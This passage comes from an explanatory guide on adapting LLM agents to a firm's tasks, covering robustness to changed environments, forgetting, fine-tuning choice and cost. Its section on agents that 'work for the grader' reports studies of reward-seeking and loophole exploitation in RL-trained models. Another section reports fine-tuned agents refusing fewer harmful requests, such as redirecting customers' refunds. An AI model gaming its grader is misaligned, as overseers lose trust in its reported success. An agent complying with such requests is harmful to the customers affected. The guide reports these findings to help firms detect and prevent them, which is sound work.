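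4. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task. AGNI keeps it if at least one attempt succeeds, the successful attempts really ran into the change and adapted to it, and none of the attempts cheated the grader.

The test sets contain 140 pairs of tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each task five times. On average, the models succeeded in 84.1% of attempts at the original Endless Terminals tasks but in only 53.4% of attempts at the altered ones. Altering the environment cost them 26 points on TB-Lite, where they ended at 37.6%, and about 16 points on Terminal-Bench 2, where they ended at 39.8%.

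AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working, so these drops don't estimate how often a real software update breaks an agent. They are more useful for comparing models. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (94.5% against 89.4%) but fewer of the altered ones (61.9% against 74.2%). A firm choosing between two models with similar scores on the original tasks could therefore pick the one that copes worse with change. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, but this result is harder to compare with the others because AGNI kept only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once.

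When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to respond, the agents recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and every model recovered at least 59%. This is the easiest remedy available to the retailer, because whoever updates the ticket system can add a line about the change to the agent's instructions.

Without that help, most agents still noticed that something was wrong. According to a language model that labelled each step of the runs, GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed, and gave up sooner. More reasoning between steps raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium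 effort.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether training on altered environments helps. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 8,000 tasks each. The table shows percentage success rates on held-out tasks from Endless Terminals.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Altered as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20% |
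| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7 | 26.3 | 38% |
| GRPO, half original and half altered versions of different tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, half original and half altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49% |
| The last of these, with a label for each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59% |

In the last row, the agent labels the purpose of each action as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Adding these labels to the prompt of the already-trained model raised its score on altered tasks by 3 points, and training with them from the start raised it by 8. Extra rewards for using the labels in sensible sequences added less than a point at best.

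With GRPO, replacing half of the ordinary tasks with altered ones more than doubled success on altered tasks and barely reduced it on the original ones. Using altered versions of the same tasks rather than of different ones changed success by only 2 points, which is within noise. A model trained with ECHO, a newer method, did nearly as well on altered tasks as this GRPO agent without practising on any, so better training on ordinary tasks can provide part of the benefit of training on altered ones.

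The gains were also smaller outside the training family. On TB-Lite, the GRPO agent's success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0%, a gain of about three tasks out of 118. The Endless Terminals test used the same task source and pipeline as the training, so the agent may have learned to handle the kinds of change that GPT-5.5 tends to generate. Singh and colleagues tested only one change at a time.

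AGNI's pipeline suits visible changes. A run can't adapt to a change it never encounters, so AGNI would probably discard a hidden change, such as the retailer's rule about closing tickets. The retailer can still use the idea to test visible changes. For example, it can move the list of reason codes in its practice copy, or make the refund form require a second confirmation, and see whether the agent adapts.

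A related approach varies the agent's strategies instead of its surroundings. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) adds a reward for solving the same task in different ways. On ALFWorld and Sokoban, agents trained this way kept competitive success rates and coped better when something in the environment broke, presumably because they could switch to another strategy.

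### Older abilities get worse

Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) defines this as a sharp drop in performance on past tasks after training on new data, which happens because the updates overwrite weights that the earlier tasks depended on.

Gu and colleagues' results include an example of lost abilities, though they were studying something else. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B solved every task in two AgentGym puzzle environments, Maze and Wordle. Fine-tuning raised its WebShop score from 9.6 to 88.9, but afterwards it solved only 32% of the tasks in each puzzle environment. Qwen3-8B fell from 80% to 16% on Maze and from 88% to 20% on Wordle. The scores are all multiples of four, which suggests only 25 tasks per environment, but a fall from 25 solved tasks to 8 is far too large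 to be noise. One possible reason is that the trajectories taught the models to act after brief reasoning, which suits shopping but harms puzzle solving. The gain on WebShop would have masked these losses in an average over all the environments.

Developers can miss this kind of loss because they test too few of the agent's abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) reviews earlier studies of forgetting and finds that most test only a small part of what a language model does in practice, often factual knowledge alone. A retailer can't test everything, but it can keep a fixed set of tests for the agent's other jobs, such as address changes, password resets and simple customer questions, and run them before and after every round of training.

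*ZGCM-1* reports that forgetting also hurts the agent's work itself. Fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model use its tools less reliably, which the team attributes to the loss of general skills that agent work relies on, such as following precise constraints and reasoning step by step. Mixing general and agent data throughout training produced a better agent than training on general data first and agent data afterwards, though the report's discussion of this finding doesn't give the size of the difference. In the final mixture, agent trajectories made up only 3.5% of 4.9 million examples, but a larger share of the tokens because they are much longer than average.

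Mixing in general data is a form of replay, and it doesn't require the original training set. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes having the starting model, Nemotron 3 Super, answer ordinary chat and instruction prompts before fine-tuning, then adding those answers to the training data, which trains the new model to respond to such prompts as the starting model did. The same approach would work for the retailer with any open model, since the model generates the replay data itself.

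Some lost abilities can be recovered. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a model for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its developers trained it on 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples and then with RL on Lean alone, after which it could no longer use tools in general. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that training it on some agent data, all of it Lean work, restored tool use outside Lean too. Lean examples would be unlikely to restore an erased skill in other domains, so the skill was probably still in the weights but no longer triggered. This result comes from one model, which is too little evidence for a firm to count on such recovery in general.

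With a LoRA add-on, the retailer can limit the damage without replay, because the harness can load the add-on only for refund tickets.

### The agent refuses fewer harmful requests

Training can also weaken a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that several models became less likely to refuse harmful tasks after fine-tuning on harmless agent data, across several kinds of work. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can act on the request. For example, a refund agent might comply with a request to send other customers' refunds to a new account.

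The refusal rate alone doesn't show what has gone wrong inside the model. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or still does but refuses less often. The team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the two kinds of request apart in eight chat models. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data.

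At the last token of the user's request, the probes worked as well on every fine-tuned model as on the original, including models that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, however, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and had moved furthest in the models that complied most. The fine-tuned models still represented the requests as harmful, but that information had less effect on how they began their answers.

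The five fine-tuning datasets were harmless, but the abstract doesn't describe them as agent data, so the finding may not carry over exactly to models trained on long tool-use trajectories. Still, the agent study also suggests that the start of the response matters. Its remedy, PING, restored refusals by adding a short piece of text at the start of the agent's response, and its probes showed the largest change at the response's first tokens. A fix at that point makes sense if the model has kept the relevant knowledge and lost only the link from it to refusing.

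PING works only if the harness can write the beginning of the model's response, which many rented models don't allow. Even without that access, anyone can check how training affects refusals. The retailer can write a few dozen requests that its agent should turn down, in the form the agent would meet them, and compare refusals before and after training. It should also count refusals of legitimate refunds, since a remedy that makes the agent refuse more requests can make it refuse legitimate ones.

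### The agent works for the grader

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek reward, an unwanted habit that spreads to other tasks. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will score and aims for that instead of what its users want. If the retailer's grader checked only for a refund reference number, a reward-seeking agent would have no reason to make sure the money arrived.

Training with flawed graders can directly produce this sort of behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four games with built-in loopholes, such as a proxy measure that the model could raise without doing the task. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

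A second cause, which doesn't depend on any one loophole, complicates the advice to train on many environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that splits the change in how often a trait appears during RL into separate training pressures that a developer can measure. The framework predicts that, with total compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

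A made-up example shows why. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over a set of ticket systems. The agent gets 1,000 attempts to learn the particular ways of each system if there are 10 systems, but only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. A habit that earns reward in every system gets practice from all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so more variety favors such habits over skills specific to one system. Working out what the grader rewards is one such habit. Reading error messages carefully is another, so the same effect probably accounts for much of the benefit of varied training.

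An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis from a toy model. With enough variety in training, reward-seeking reasoning became dominant no matter how rare it was at the start, but the rarer it was, the more variety it needed. The model is deliberately simple, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but can't be used to estimate how much variety a real training run would need.

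*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides direct evidence from production training. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive points in an RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned each version on invented documents stating that its grader preferred one thing and its users or some other authority preferred another, then measured which preference the model followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. To check that the method detects reward-seeking, Apollo Research also trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit its graders. The trained model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

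In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. Olmo's RL may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3's training. Properly testing the prediction about variety would require varying the number of environments in a large run while keeping compute fixed, which nobody has yet done.

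The proposed remedies are mostly untested. A reader of *Physics of RL* suggested rewarding responses that stay on task, but called this a band-aid. In the toy model from Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a trait that is already common when RL begins increases faster than a rare one, so the habits a model acquires in pre-training, mid-training and SFT matter. This is a reason to remove shortcut-taking runs from the data used before RL, as NVIDIA did when it filtered its mid-training trajectories for leaked solutions.

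A retailer that trains on a single ticket system adds little variety, so by this argument its own RL should mostly teach local skills. The greater risks are a grader that passes some failed tickets and habits the purchased model already has. To look for both, the retailer can set aside test tickets on which an easy check and the real goal disagree, such as refunds that produce a reference number but never reach the customer. If the agent's score on the easy check rises during training but the ledger shows no more completed refunds, the agent has learned to satisfy the grader.

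## Choosing and costing a method for a new task

The choice of method depends on whether the firm can change the model's weights, how many demonstrations it has, whether it can reset the environment and score the agent's attempts, and how many times the agent will run. In the table, "many" runs means enough for fine-tuning to pay for itself, a number estimated at the end of this section.

| Weights | Demonstrations | Reset and scoring | Runs | Where to start | Reason |
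|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | No | Any | Written instructions, with a person checking the early runs | Each corrected run becomes a demonstration |
| Fixed | Some | No | Any | Demonstrations in the prompt, with the clerk's reasons | Quick to try and to undo |
| Fixed | Any | Yes | Any | The same, then rewrite the instructions after failed attempts | Failures reveal rules that the recordings never state |
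| Changeable | Any | Either | Few | As for fixed weights | Savings on prompt tokens never repay the training |
| Changeable | Under about 100 | No | Many | Prompting, while staff record more runs | There is too little data to train on and also hold some out |
| Changeable | Hundreds | No | Many | SFT | There is enough data, but no way to score RL attempts |
| Changeable | Under about 100 | Yes | Many | Prompting, then SFT on the prompted agent's successful runs | The practice copy supplies the missing trajectories |
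| Changeable | Hundreds | Yes | Many | SFT, then RL if progress stalls | SFT makes successes common enough for RL to learn from |

The cut-off of 100 is rough. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, and in the Kimi-Dev experiments 100 trajectories helped a lot only when the starting model was well prepared. A task whose grader passes bad outcomes should be treated as having no grader.

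Meta-learning is missing from the table because it needs many related practice tasks. A software vendor that installs agents in hundreds of customers' systems might have enough of them, but a firm with a single system doesn't.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

In December 2026, ordinary customers can't fine-tune the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Its price list, *Flagship models*, lists fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Both models and their tuned versions shut down on 14 January 2027, so a model tuned on the last possible day would work for nine days.

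Anthropic's *Glossary* states that the Claude API does not currently offer fine-tuning, though customers can ask their Anthropic contact about it. Amazon Bedrock offers it for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, which is the only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

Google allows more, but only for its smaller models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, SFT for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November, 11 weeks after the model itself. By then Google had released Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The two models will cost the same per token of new input and output once 3.8 Flash's introductory pricing ends on 31 December. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists tuning prices for several Gemini 3 models but none for Gemini 4. Google offers RL for Gemini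 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, but not 3.8 Flash.

Open-weight models offer the most freedom. Thinking Machines trains LoRA adapters for models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (*Models & Pricing*). Amazon runs RL on open models without requiring customers to manage servers. Amazon Bedrock supports GPT-OSS and Qwen models (AWS, February 2026), and Amazon SageMaker AI supports others with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

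| Model | Provider | Price per million training tokens | Price of 18 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Thinking Machines | $32.00 | $576 |
| GPT-4.1 (existing customers only) | OpenAI | $25.00 | $450 |
| GLM-5.3 | Thinking Machines | $14.58 | $262 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | $10.00 | $180 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinking Machines | $4.10 | $74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | $3.00 | $54 |
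| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | $1.50 | $27 |

The last column is the size of the training run in the example below. Google charges for the tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, so a firm pays for the instructions and tool outputs in each trajectory as well as the agent's actions.

Running a tuned model adds to the cost of training it. Thinking Machines offers serverless inference, still in beta, only for its own Inkling models, so a firm that tunes Qwen for daily use will probably need to rent a server or find another host.

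### A worked case: an insurer's claims system

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to handle claims in its internal system. The agent opens the claim, checks the policy, compares the repair estimate with the policy limit, and either approves payment or refers the claim to a specialist. The insurer has recordings of clerks handling 20 claims, a sandbox (a resettable practice copy of the system), and a program that checks the final state of each claim there. It expects 1,500 claims a month. According to the table, the insurer should start with prompting and, if that falls short, try SFT on the agent's own successful runs.

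The insurer puts 8 of the recorded claims in the adaptation set and 12 in the final test set, keeping claims from the same incident in the same set. Twelve claims are too few to compare methods. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error is 14 percentage points, so the agent could easily solve anywhere from four to ten of the 12 claims.

Staff can build more test claims in the sandbox, because a test claim needs only a starting state and a correct outcome, not a recording. They copy 100 closed claims into the sandbox, and a clerk works through each one to confirm that the grader accepts the right result. Sixty join the final test, which brings it to 72 claims and cuts the standard error to 5.8 points. The other 40 form a development set for choosing between versions of the agent.

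Running two agents on the same 72 claims helps further, because only the claims where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose they differ on 20 claims and one agent wins 15 of those. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the winner is better. That is a net gain of 10 claims, or 14 percentage points, and the test will miss most smaller improvements.

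The insurer then works through the first method, prompting:

1. It runs the agent on the development set with written instructions and no demonstrations.
2. It adds the two recordings closest to each new claim, with the clerk's reason for every step. Two are enough to start with, since ten demonstrations did little better than one in the AdaptAgent study.
3. It runs the agent on separate practice claims, revises the instructions after failures, and reruns the development set. It stops after ten revisions, or after three in a row that fail to solve at least two more claims than the best version so far.
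4. It tries the best prompt on one or two other models.

At about $0.20 a run, ten revisions cost roughly $80 on the development set, plus the cost of the practice runs. The insurer should set a target in advance, say 90%, and run the final test if the agent reaches it. If the agent falls short because it lacks a fact, such as a rule that water damage always goes to a specialist, the insurer should add that fact to its instructions, since fine-tuning on the agent's own runs can't supply it. If the rule is already in the prompt but the agent often ignores it, fine-tuning might help.

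For the second method, the insurer copies another 200 closed claims into the sandbox and collects 400 successful runs, with no more than three from any claim so that easy claims don't dominate. At a 60% success rate, this takes about 670 attempts. It fine-tunes on 100 runs, then 200, then 400, and stops early if doubling the runs solves fewer than two more development claims, averaged over three evaluations. It deploys the tuned agent only if the final test shows a clear gain, or a similar score at a worthwhile saving. The agent must also pass the checks for renamed tools, lost abilities and weakened refusals.

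RL would come third. At a 60% success rate on every claim, fewer than 2% of groups of eight attempts would be all successes or all failures, so almost every group would give RL something to learn from. But the insurer would have to switch to a model that supports RL, and any flaw in its grader would do more damage. The Gemini service accepts reward functions written in Python or run by a model, but the insurer should first confirm that these can score a 30-step run in its sandbox.

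### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning has an upfront cost $C$, and it saves an amount $s$ on every task by removing the demonstrations from the prompt. If both agents succeed equally often, it pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{C}{s}$$

tasks. Suppose each recording is 10,000 tokens long and a claim takes 30 calls. Two recordings then add 600,000 tokens per claim. At an invented flat price of $0.30 per million tokens, that is $0.18. If fine-tuning costs $1,300, the amount Shen and colleagues estimated for one code repository, it pays back after about 7,200 claims. At 1,500 claims a month, that takes nearly five months.

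Real prices aren't flat, because providers charge less for recently processed, or cached, text. For each claim, they charge close to full price for the two recordings on the first call, or slightly more if they charge for writing to the cache, and the cached price on the other 29 calls. The table also assumes 5,000 tokens of instructions and a 10,000-token run, of which the model writes 3,000.

| Model | One claim, no demonstrations | Two demonstrations add | Total | Can new customers fine-tune it? |
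|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.04 | $0.06 | $0.10 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $0.09 | $0.12 | $0.20 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from 12 January 2027 | $0.07 | $0.08 | $0.15 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.09 | $0.11 | $0.20 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.38 | $0.43 | $0.81 | No |

For Gemini 3.8 Flash at January prices, the 670 attempts cost about $137. Training for three passes over 400 runs of 15,000 tokens each, instructions included, uses 18 million tokens and costs $180. If an engineer spends 14 hours on the work at $70 an hour, the total is again about $1,300. The saving is $0.117 per claim, so the break-even point is about 11,100 claims, or a little over seven months. Most of the upfront cost is staff time, and the break-even point would be about 2,700 claims if only Google's charges were counted.

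Cheaper caching makes fine-tuning harder to justify on cost alone. A cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only a twentieth as much on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Sol. The insurer could prompt Hydrogen, a newer model, for $0.15 per claim. A tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost only about $0.06 less per claim.

The price of running a tuned model can also depend on where it runs. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* gives the price as 1.5 times the base price from Gemini 3 onwards. According to the price list, this applies only outside the global endpoint, and a footnote seems to exempt 3.8 Flash. An insurer that has to keep its data in one region should therefore ask Google whether the surcharge applies. If it does, it covers every token the tuned agent uses, and the break-even point rises to about 16,000 claims.

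Small differences in success rate can outweigh all of this. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes, or $5, to repair a failed claim. A tuned agent that succeeds 5 percentage points more often saves another $0.25 per claim and pays back after about 3,500 claims. If it succeeds 2.3 points less often, the extra repairs cancel the whole saving on tokens. Detecting a gap that small would take about 6,900 live claims for each agent, or nine months at this firm's volume, which is longer than the payback period. By the same calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $0.61 more per claim than Gemini 3.8 Flash with the same prompt, would have to solve about 12 more claims in every hundred to be worth its price.

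### The cost of tuning again

The tuned model works only as long as its base model stays available and the claims system stays much the same. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Thinking Machines retired 19 models on 12 June 2026, after which customers could no longer train or run them there. If the base model is open, a firm that has saved its LoRA add-on could still run the tuned model elsewhere, but would have to set that up.

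A small change to the claims system may need only a new line in the instructions. New forms or new approval steps probably require updating the sandbox, collecting new runs and training again. Suppose each repeat costs $700, less than the first time because the scripts already exist. With the same saving of $0.117 per claim, the insurer needs this many claims in the first year to break even:

| Repeats in the first year | Total cost | Claims needed |
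|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,300 | 11,100 |
| 1 | $2,000 | 17,100 |
| 2 | $2,700 | 23,100 |
| 4 | $4,100 | 35,000 |

The insurer handles 18,000 claims a year, so fine-tuning would save it about $2,100 on tokens. After paying for the tuning, it would gain about $800 if it never repeats the tuning, gain about $100 if it repeats it once, and lose about $600 if it repeats it twice. A prompted agent also needs retesting after each change, but it rarely needs new training data. At this volume, the insurer should keep the prompted agent unless the tuned one solves clearly more claims.
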